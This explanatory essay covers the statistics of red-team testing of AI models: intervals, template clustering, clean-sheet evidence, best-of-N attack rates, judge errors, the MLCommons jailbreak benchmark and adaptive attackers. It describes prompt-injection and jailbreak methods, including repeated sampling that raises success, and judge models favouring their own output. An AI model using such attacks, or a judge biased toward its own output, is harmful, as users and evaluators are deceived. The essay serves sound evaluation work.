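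Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The same thing can happen with email. Suppose that 400 of the 500 messages are polite requests, of which 1 succeeded (0.25%), and 100 are fake system notices, of which 4 succeeded (4%). The overall rate of 1.0% depends on the team's decision to write four times as many requests as notices. In a population with the opposite mix, the same two rates would average 3.25%. If the team reported 1.0% for that population, its estimate would be too low by a factor of about three, even if every run was carried out correctly. Testing another 50,000 messages in the same proportions would make the team more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

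One remedy is to shrink the claim to "messages that this team would write, working in this way". That is a population of sorts, though few readers will care about it. The other is to change how the team collects messages. It could list the kinds of attack, decide how much each kind should count, and choose at random within each kind. The weights would still be a judgement, but other people could see them and try different ones. (Whether the result resembles the mail that reaches real users is a question about production.)

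### The interval around 1.0%

Suppose for now that the 500 messages are independent random draws from the right population. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the rate then runs from about 0.33% to 2.32%. If the true rate were 2.32%, a test of 500 messages would give five or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.33%, the test would give five or more only 2.5% of the time. So the true rate could plausibly be as low as a third of the observed rate, or more than twice as high.

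The 95% describes the method. If many teams ran such tests and computed their intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

A more familiar shortcut takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error here is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99/500}$, or about 0.45 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.13% to 1.87%. Both ends are too low. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) repeats a warning from emergency medicine that such approximations can fail when events are rare. With no successes at all, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%, wrongly implying that the true rate is known exactly.

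Most benchmark papers give no interval. In Bean and colleagues' review, 16.0% of the papers used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results.

Even the exact interval takes the judge at its word. It describes the rate at which this judge would record successes, false alarms included.

### Five hundred messages from fifty templates

Few teams write 500 messages from scratch. Suppose this team wrote 50 templates and made ten versions of each by changing names, dates and phrasing. If the assistant resists nine versions of a template, it will probably resist the tenth, so the tenth version adds less information than a message from a new template would.

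The standard correction comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains it for tests of language models. It depends on the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between clusters (here, templates). If $\rho$ is 0, two versions of a template are no more alike in their results than any other two messages. If $\rho$ is 1, all ten versions always give the same result. With $m$ messages in each cluster, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor called the design effect. For $\rho = 0.1$,

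$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9.$$

The effective sample size is 500 divided by 1.9, or about 263, so the team's 500 tests were roughly as informative as 263 independent ones. The standard error is about 38% larger than the simple formula gives, since $\sqrt{1.9} \approx 1.38$.

Adding versions is a poor way to make up the loss. With $\rho$ at 0.1, a hundred versions of each of the 50 templates would give the team 5,000 messages but an effective sample size of only 459. The effective sample size would stay below 500 however many versions the team added.

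The correction can be much larger than in this example. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for these clusters of questions made the standard errors three times as large.

### Why 263 is only an approximation

The design effect only corrects a variance, so 263 cannot simply be treated as the sample size for an exact interval, which requires whole numbers of independent trials and successes. One per cent of 263 is 2.63 successes. Rounding down to 2 gives an upper limit of 2.7%, and rounding up to 3 gives 3.3%.

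Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore advises evaluators to compute the exact interval on the original counts and to report beside it an interval from a model that represents the clustering directly. One such model is the beta-binomial, in which each template has its own success rate and $\rho$ determines how much these rates vary. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula, equivalent to the one below, for the chance that a cluster of $m$ trials contains no success when the average rate is $p$:

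$$\Pr(\text{no success in } m) = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{b+i}{a+b+i}, \qquad a = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \quad b = \frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

For ten versions, a true rate of 1% and $\rho = 0.1$, this comes to 0.932. The chance that all 50 templates produce no success is $0.932^{50}$, or about 3.0%. The chance of a clean result would be 0.7% with 500 independent messages and 7.1% with 263, the effective sample size. Clustering does make a clean result more likely, but the effective sample size overstates the increase here.

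The value 0.1 is also an assumption, and five successes are too few to check it properly. It would help to know which templates they came from, because Miller's formula for clustered standard errors uses the agreement observed within clusters instead of an assumed correlation. The standard error is 0.42 percentage points if the five successes came from five different templates, about the same as without clustering, and 0.99 if they all came from one. A reader who sees only "5 of 500" can't tell which is the case. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues more generally that many faults in a test can't be diagnosed from its overall score.

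Clustered standard errors are useful as a warning in a test like this, but they are not a reliable basis for an interval. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that these errors are too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, and the email test has exactly 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated clustered data, and only the intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

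Repeated runs of one message form a cluster too. If the team ran each of its messages ten times, it would have 5,000 results but still only 500 messages. The repeats would help to show what a rate of 1% means, since it could mean that every message works one time in a hundred or that one message in a hundred works every time. Chouldechova and colleagues saw how much this difference can matter when they sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models. Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, left the average success rate of a single response at about 0.2 over most of the temperature range. But more of the prompts now had some chance of success, so an attacker with 49 tries did better.

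Kaur gives a real example of prompts being confused with responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so they would be more interested in the rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the card.

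### When nothing succeeds

If the judge had counted no successes, the observed rate would be 0%, but the true rate could still be higher. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this point to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

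$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step is to apply the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 0.6% for 500 clean messages. For a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests, the rule gives 0.58% and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one in 174.

These limits are one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error on the high side. The interval for 5 of 500 was two-sided, with 2.5% on each side. Calculated that way, the upper limit for 0 in 520 would be 0.71%, so a report should state which kind of limit it gives.

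If the 500 clean messages came from the 50 templates, the limit rises from 0.60% to about 0.85% under the beta-binomial model. The company may reasonably regard either limit as good news, but neither supports the claim that "the assistant can't be fooled".

The limit also applies to a single trial, and converting it into a limit for a longer attack takes further assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators start an AI agent at the beginning of each step, ten times per step, and it fails all forty times. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, they can claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it could make at least 169 attempts with at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If the agent keeps its progress, they can claim this for 10 attempts. Both results also assume that the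 agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than from the prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check.

### How far should a clean result change anyone's mind?

An upper limit shows which rates are hard to reconcile with a clean result, but not how much that result should increase someone's belief in the system's safety. Kaur tries to quantify that increase.

She compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the harm rate is at an elevated level $p_u$. Under the second, it is at an acceptable level $p_s = r p_u$, where $r$ is a fraction that she usually sets to 0.5, so that "acceptable" means half the elevated rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

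$$\Lambda_0 = \frac{(1-p_u)^n}{(1-p_s)^n} = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate relative to the acceptable one by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

With 520 clean prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.073. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the elevated rate a probability of about 7%. But with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. A clean result is quite likely under both hypotheses, so it barely favours either.

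To find the number of prompts for a required shift, set $\Lambda_0$ to be no more than a threshold $\tau$ and take logarithms:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{\ln(1-p_s)-\ln(1-p_u)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{p_u-p_s}.$$

How strict $\tau$ should be depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. If the harm is ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times larger.

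At some point it becomes too large to run. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds within a given testing budget. For a benchmark, the strongest result in favour of safety is a clean sheet on the largest number of prompts the evaluators can afford, $N_{\max}$. Rescoring or regrouping the same results can't raise the ceiling. Putting $N_{\max}$ into the formula, with $r p_u$ in place of $p_s$, and solving for $p_u$ gives the boundary:

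$$p_{\min} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{(1-r)\,N_{\max}}.$$

Below this rate, no affordable benchmark can shift the odds by the required factor, even if every prompt comes back clean. With 100,000 prompts and $r = 0.5$, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000 for halving the odds and about 1 in 22,000 for reducing them tenfold. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 clean prompts multiply the odds by only 0.61.

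Kaur also calculates a simpler quantity, the false-certification probability. This is the chance, $(1-p)^n$, that a system with harm rate $p$ shows no harm in $n$ prompts. With 520 prompts, it is 59.4% at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.5% at 1 in 100. Because of the name, the 59.4% could be misread as the chance that a system that showed no harm has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. That chance also depends on how plausible the rate was before the test.

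She combines these results in a "claims ladder", which shows how many clean prompts each claim requires.

| Claim, from Kaur | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a 95% upper limit | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds shift twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
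| The odds shift tenfold towards safety | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A suite of that size could support every claim in the first column and the first two in the second. Beyond those, it could support only an upper limit. This kind of claim is weaker than it looks, since even ten prompts with no failures give an upper limit of 26%.

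### A clean sheet against a single failure

Kaur finds that when harm is common enough, observing no failures is stronger evidence than observing a single failure, but it is weaker evidence when harm is rare.

The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in $n$ trials is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The factor $1/r$ appears because the failure is $1/r$ times as likely under the elevated rate. The other factor comes from the $n-1$ trials without a failure, which still count in the system's favour. The table shows both ratios, the factors by which the odds change, for 520 prompts and $r = 0.5$. The second row is an additional case calculated with the same formulas.

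| Elevated and acceptable rates | Expected failures | Effect of a clean sheet | Effect of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 5.2 and 2.6 | 14 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.7 times towards acceptable | 1.2 times towards elevated |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards elevated |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.005 and 0.003 | almost none | 2.0 times towards elevated |

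In the top row, the elevated rate predicts about five failures, so seeing none would be surprising if that rate were correct. In the bottom row, both hypotheses predict no failures almost every time, so seeing none does almost nothing to distinguish them. A failure would be very unlikely under either hypothesis, but twice as likely under the elevated one.

The two results are equally strong evidence at a rate of about $\ln(1/r)/[2n(1-r)]$, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. According to Kaur's summary, a clean sheet outweighs a single reproduced failure above this rate, which is easy to misread as meaning that the two results always support opposite conclusions. Kaur notes that above twice the crossing rate, or 0.27%, one failure also favours the acceptable rate. In the top row, for example, one failure is much closer to the 2.6 failures expected at the acceptable rate than to 5.2. The clean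 sheet is therefore the stronger of two opposing results only between 0.13% and 0.27%, and neither of Kaur's examples above the crossing rate (1% and 0.5%) lies in that range.

None of this weakens a reproduced failure as proof that a system is vulnerable. The ratios only concern how often it fails.

### How much the ladder can bear

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company. This hardly matters for the formulas. She describes the mathematics as elementary, and anyone can check the figures with a calculator. The assumptions that go into the formulas deserve more scrutiny.

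The most important assumption is that only two harm rates are possible. In the first column of the ladder, a tenfold shift "towards safety" is a shift from 1% towards 0.5%, and an assistant that obeys one hostile message in 200 may not meet anyone's standard of safety. The 520 clean prompts that provide this shift can hardly distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. The choice of $r$ also matters. If "acceptable" meant a harm rate of zero, a tenfold shift at 1% would need 230 prompts instead of 458. A fuller analysis would spread the prior belief over all possible rates. If every rate is considered equally likely at the start, 520 clean prompts leave a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%, which matches the exact upper limit and doesn't require choosing two rates.

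The harm rates are also assumed. Kaur calls her reference values "defensible rather than authoritative" because few published estimates exist, and she doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm lies below the boundary. She sometimes writes as if a laboratory could look up a category's base rate and use it to decide what it may claim, but a laboratory that knew the rate wouldn't need the test. The ladder makes more sense as a planning tool, with $p_u$ as the rate the laboratory wants to rule out. The laboratory can choose that rate before testing, without knowing the true one.

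The ladder also assumes independent trials, so the numbers in it are minimums for any benchmark built from templates. With ten versions per template and $\rho = 0.1$, the beta-binomial model puts the requirement for a tenfold shift at 1% at about 660 prompts. If evaluators count each message in an adaptive attack as a separate trial, they will overstate their evidence much more, because the attacker chose each message in the light of the last. (Such attacks can also provide far more evidence per trial, if they work much more often on unsafe systems than on safe ones.)

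Finally, the limit of 100,000 prompts is a guess about budgets. It is not unreasonably high, since OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work covered more than 54,000 tasks. A laboratory that could afford ten million independent trials would lower the boundary a hundredfold. Automated tools can already produce millions of prompts cheaply, but if those are variations on a few hundred templates, they will barely lower the boundary.

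## Comparing two systems or two defences

Suppose the company also tests a rival assistant on the same 500 messages, and the judge counts 20 successes instead of 5. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because if the two assistants were equally vulnerable, 25 successes would split at least this unevenly only about 0.4% of the time. But the difference alone does not show that the first assistant is more secure in general.

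That is still an inference, because it goes beyond the 500 messages and assumes that the two counts measure the same thing equally well. The harness may have given each message to the rival several times, or the judge may misread the rival's replies, and a significance test can't detect either problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. "Conceptual coherence" requires the estimands, the quantities the two rates are meant to measure, to be comparable. "Measurement validity" requires each rate to be a valid measurement of its estimand. In their medical analogy, comparing three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new one would violate conceptual coherence, however many patients the study enrolled.

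Running an identical test on two systems can still give an unfair comparison. If one system's developer had trained it on the test messages, the test would partly measure how well the system remembered them. A fair comparison can also use different tests. For example, an evaluator who wants to compare toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxic speech but different prompts for each language.

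### The best of 392 responses against one

Two attack success rates can estimate different things, because the term leaves several choices to the evaluator. Suppose one attack works on half of the goals and a second works on the other half. An evaluator who picks the better attack for each goal will report 100%, while one who picks the single best attack for all goals will report 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers use the name "Top-1" for both methods.

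In the study mentioned earlier, which took 392 responses per prompt, the mismatch came from the number of attempts. The study compared its own method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on Llama 2 13B Chat. It reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, respectively, and concluded that its own method was more effective.

For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each prompt, and the judge ruled only on the one a scoring model chose as most promising. For the established method, they generated one response per prompt. The 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response does.

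These two numbers can't show whether Generation Exploitation is the better method. The established method had produced 500 versions of its attack for each prompt, and the study used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to try 392 of those versions and count a success if any of them worked.

They also tested how much an attacker gains from persistence alone. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unmodified prompts from another study, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies highly random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The other study had reported success rates of 31% for the same prompts and model with a single attempt each, and 88% for LAA, the best of the 17 jailbreaks it tested.

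The two studies used different judges, so some or all of the best jailbreak's five-point lead over plain repetition could come from the judging, and a shared judge might also reveal a larger gap. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most replies, and they conclude only that sophisticated jailbreaks may do little better than repetition. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and scores it on its best attempt should show that it beats this baseline. The prompts came from the set in which many requests labelled harmful turned out not to be clearly forbidden, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model does something it shouldn't.

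### What 1% means after a hundred attempts

If each attempt with a given message succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

The email team tried each of its 500 messages once and got a success rate of 1%. That rate is consistent with two cases that give different results when an attacker can retry. If every message has a 1% chance on each attempt, an attacker who sends one message 100 times will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If 5 of the messages always succeed and the other 495 never do, the rate after 100 attempts is still 1%.

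These two cases are the extremes, so with independent attempts and an average chance of 1%, the rate over 100 attempts must lie between 1% and 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attack success rates, warns that putting an average rate into the formula generally gives the wrong answer. The formula gives too high a rate whenever the chances vary between messages, and never one that is too low. If the chances followed the beta distribution from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same message, about one message in five would succeed within 100 attempts.

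The number of attempts per message can reverse a comparison. Suppose that each of 500 messages has an independent 1% chance of succeeding on every attempt against assistant A, while 10 of them always succeed against assistant B and the rest never do. With one attempt per message, B looks twice as vulnerable, with a success rate of 2% against A's 1%. After 100 attempts per message, 63% of the messages will have succeeded at least once against A, but still only 2% against B. Which assistant is more secure depends on how many attempts the threat model allows.

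With ten attempts at each message, about 48 different messages should succeed at least once against A, while against B the same 10 would succeed every time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution to the results of a few attempts per request, then uses it to estimate the success rate over many more attempts without running hundreds of them. The estimate is only as good as the fitted distribution, and a few attempts provide little information about messages that work once in a thousand tries. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure, since the attempts are then no longer independent.

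Scoring an attack by the best of many attempts also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which examines how reliably language models judge attacks, found that for some methods a single flagged response is very weak evidence that the attack worked. Correcting for false alarms significantly lowered the reported success rates of several methods. A method given many attempts therefore has an unfair advantage over a method given one, because it has more chances both to succeed and to be wrongly counted as successful. The paper suggests collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

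### When the judge's errors differ

Two systems can be equally vulnerable and still get different scores from the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks succeed against both systems half of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but its errors differ between the two systems. Their figures imply the rates in this table, and the last column is calculated from those rates using the judge-error formula given earlier.

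| | True success rate | Real successes the judge catches | Failed attacks it wrongly flags | Expected measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 76% | 16% | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |

Anyone who sees only the measured rates will conclude that B is more vulnerable. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem.

Errors that are the same for both systems do less damage. Subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

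$$\text{expected difference} = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A - \alpha_B).$$

A judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes would shrink a true difference of 10 percentage points to 6. As long as it flags successes more often than failures, it won't, on average, make the worse system look like the better one.

In practice, judges are likely to make more errors on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, which rarely happened with other models. Other research has found that language models favour their own output when acting as judges. The attack can also affect the error rate, since strings of nonsense characters may lead a model to produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

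The choice of judge can change which of two models appears more vulnerable. In one reported result, a rule-based judge put the success rate of a jailbreak at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the same jailbreak, the rates were 64% and 36%. The two judges differ by 40 percentage points on Haiku, so at least one of them must be badly wrong about that model.

The remedy is to measure the judge's errors separately for each system and type of attack. The email company would check transcripts from both assistants. If most of the rival's 20 "successes" are harmless summaries that quote the hidden instruction, the apparent difference may disappear.

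### How many prompts a comparison needs

Two good systems are hard to compare because attacks on them rarely succeed. Suppose a new filter halves the assistant's attack success rate, from 1% to 0.5%, and the team tests 500 messages with the filter and 500 without it. In about 23% of such tests, there would be at least as many successful attacks with the filter as without it. Even five successful attacks without the filter and none with it would be inconclusive by the usual 5% threshold, because if the filter did nothing, all five would fall in the same group about 6% of the time.

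The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two separate samples, the standard approximation for the number of prompts in each is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates. The value of $z_\alpha$ sets the risk of a false positive and is 1.6449 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The value of $z_\beta$ sets the power and is 0.8416 for 80% power. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives about 3,679 prompts per system, as Kaur reports. She gives 4,670 for a two-sided test, which is appropriate if the filter might also make things worse.

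Kaur estimates that the eight public test suites she examined would detect this halving between 15% and 59% of the time. AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, would detect it 23% of the time. Putting an upper limit on a single system's rate requires far fewer prompts, so a suite can be large enough to do that but too small for a comparison. A halving is easier to detect when harm is more common. At a rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough prompts to detect one, but at 0.1%, detection would require about 37,000 prompts per system.

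These figures assume independent prompts. If each sample consisted of ten versions of each template, with the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, the required sample size would rise from 3,679 to nearly 7,000. A team that finds no significant difference between two defences after 500 messages each should therefore report that the test was too small to settle the question, not that the defences are equally good.

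### Whether the ranking holds on another test

The result of even a sound, well-powered comparison may depend on the choice of benchmark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in the same order. They mostly did for abilities such as reasoning, but for safety concepts such as refusal and bias, the correlations between rankings were often weak, and some were close to zero or negative.

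Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks' rankings better than a shared concept did. For instance, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with free answers. They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because "refusal" may cover several different things. But the finding means that anyone who claims "A is safer than B" should name the benchmark.

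In their results, models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on benchmarks of harmless requests that a model should answer. A filter that halves successful attacks may likewise do so by blocking more of everything, so the company should also compare how much legitimate mail each version handles correctly.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, has built a test that compares each system with itself. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 264 harmful requests in plain form, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They then rewrote the requests with known jailbreak techniques and gave them to the same models again. An automated judge classified each response as violating a safety standard or not.

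The Resilience Gap is the share of non-violating responses (NVR) to the plain requests minus the share under attack:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}.$$

Across all eight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The share of non-violating responses therefore fell from 88.92% to 81.35%.

Using the same underlying requests in both conditions ensures that differences in their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the gap measures the change in unsafe responses, not their level. If one system goes from 2% unsafe responses to 10% and another goes from 40% to 41%, the second has the smaller gap (1 point rather than 8) but is far less safe. Maple and colleagues therefore treat baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. They advise reading both alongside a measure of capability,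 because a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

The average also obscures a large difference between the smaller and larger systems. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. A fourth, GPT-OSS 120B, had a gap of 3.3 points.

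A negative gap could be good news, because the system may have learned to recognise a jailbreak and refuse it, perhaps even when the request inside is harmless. But the system may instead have failed to understand the rewritten request, in which case its harmless answer has nothing to do with safety. The judge may also have missed harmful content in a response that was encoded or oddly formatted. Maple and colleagues offer all these explanations and say they can't tell from their results which are correct. Failure to understand seems less likely for large models than for small ones, but nobody has checked. They are considering a useful test that would separate refusals triggered by the form of a jailbreak from refusals triggered by the harmful request.

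The judge is a serious concern here. On a set of human-labelled responses to jailbreaks, it passed 16.4% of the violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violating. Its false-alarm rate must have been far lower on the benchmark's plain requests. Eight systems answering 264 plain requests produce 2,112 responses, and at a 37.9% false-alarm rate the judge would have flagged about 800 of them even if all were safe. An unsafe rate of 11.08% corresponds to only 234.

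The gap is a difference between two conditions, so judge errors that were the same in both would shrink it without changing its sign, but errors that differ could create a gap or hide one. Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough to compare systems with one another, but acknowledge that its errors may vary between systems and conditions. Without error rates for each system, readers can't tell how much of the ranking to trust.

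One of the smaller systems, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct Turbo, was also at a disadvantage. Maple and colleagues had used it to help choose the most effective attack settings, and one attack used essentially the same model to write its prompts. They disclose this and say Qwen's gap may be too large as a result.

They also warn against comparing the new average, 7.57 points, with the 19.8 points that version 0.5 of the benchmark reported for text systems. The two versions used different systems, requests, attacks and judges, so the lower figure does not by itself show a great improvement in safety. The three smaller systems in the new version average about 21 points, close to the old figure.

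## Allowing for attackers who adapt

The email team wrote its 500 messages in advance and sent each one once. A real attacker whose first message fails can write a different one. A confidence interval doesn't allow for that, because it only covers further messages of the same kind.

### Why no test can show that a system is secure

The asymmetry between "vulnerable" and "robust" applies to computer security in general, not only to AI. Herley (2016) stated in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that observation can show a system to be insecure, but no test can establish that an arbitrary system is secure. Simple systems can be exceptions. An engineer can check that only one code opens a four-digit lock by trying all 10,000, but nobody can test a system on every possible email.

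Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that observation can refute the claim that a countermeasure is sufficient for security, but not the claim that it is necessary. One successful attack on an assistant with a mail filter shows that the filter is not sufficient. To show that the filter is not necessary, a critic would have to produce an assistant that is secure without it, and no observation can establish that an assistant is secure. Security advice therefore accumulates, because people can always argue for another measure but can never show that an existing one is unnecessary. Herley blames this for slow progress in the field, since useless measures persist and use up resources that could reduce harm elsewhere.

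Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, connect the argument to the philosophy of science. Deduction gives certainty only about what follows from its assumptions, while induction gives general claims about the world, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan can overturn. A mathematical proof that a design is secure therefore applies to a real system only as far as the system fits the proof's assumptions, and people have to check that fit by observation.

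Herley and van Oorschot also draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be possible to refute. "No true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge" cannot be refuted, because the speaker can always deny that a Scotsman who takes sugar is a true one. "The assistant resists realistic attacks" has the same defect if the company can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. They recommend stating in advance what evidence would refute the claim.

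*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a plan for testing defences that monitor an agent's actions. The tests use a strong attacker who knows the monitors' rules. If the monitors keep the attacker's successes near zero, that is evidence that they are better than earlier defences. If they fail as the earlier ones did, their published success rates did not measure security.

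### A reply, and what survives it

In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) dispute the view of science behind many complaints about security research. They discuss five complaints: that experiments are impossible, that nobody can reproduce results, that security has no laws of nature, that researchers lack a common vocabulary, and that the field is "just engineering". They trace many of these to logical empiricism, a movement that began in Vienna between the wars and treated science as a system of logical statements tied to observations. Later philosophers largely modified or abandoned that view.

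They think Popper's criterion is too narrow as well. It doesn't cover how to design reliable observations or choose a framework for interpreting them, which they consider more important than whether a claim is falsifiable. They would rather see researchers make structured observations, look for mechanisms that explain them, and test the explanations in several ways.

This correction is useful because an explanation can support a much broader claim than a count of failed attacks. Suppose the assistant never forwards a private file in 500 attacks, and the engineers find that it has no tool for sending files. That explanation also covers messages nobody has written yet. But Herley's asymmetry remains, because the explanation may be wrong. For example, the assistant might be able to paste the file's contents into a calendar invitation.

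The whole argument holds if "secure" means secure against everyone. But the company could make a narrower claim, such as that an outsider who knows nothing about the defences and can send 100 messages has less than a 5% chance of making this version forward a file. Trials with such outsiders could provide evidence for or against that claim, though they couldn't prove it, because no trials can prove a claim about untested cases.

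Testing can also refute a limited claim of necessity. "The assistant needs the filter to keep such outsiders' success rate below 5%" is false if the rate stays below 5% with the filter off. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the system under test. A standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so no filter was necessary to keep that attack's success rate below 1%. This result doesn't show whether the model needs a filter against other attackers.

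If a claim covers only certain attackers, the threat model has to describe them well enough for people to agree on whether a test used the right ones. This is easy when the attacker is a fixed list of 500 messages and much harder when it is a person who will think of something new.

### What a fixed attack set leaves out

A fixed attack set mostly contains attacks that worked on earlier systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of testing new defences on these old prompts. Many developers also build defences using examples of known attacks. A low attack success rate may then show only that the defence blocks the attacks used to build it.

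*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as a message that plants something in the assistant's memory one week and causes harm in a later one. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain. The 500 emails don't test for such attacks either, because each one had a fresh session.

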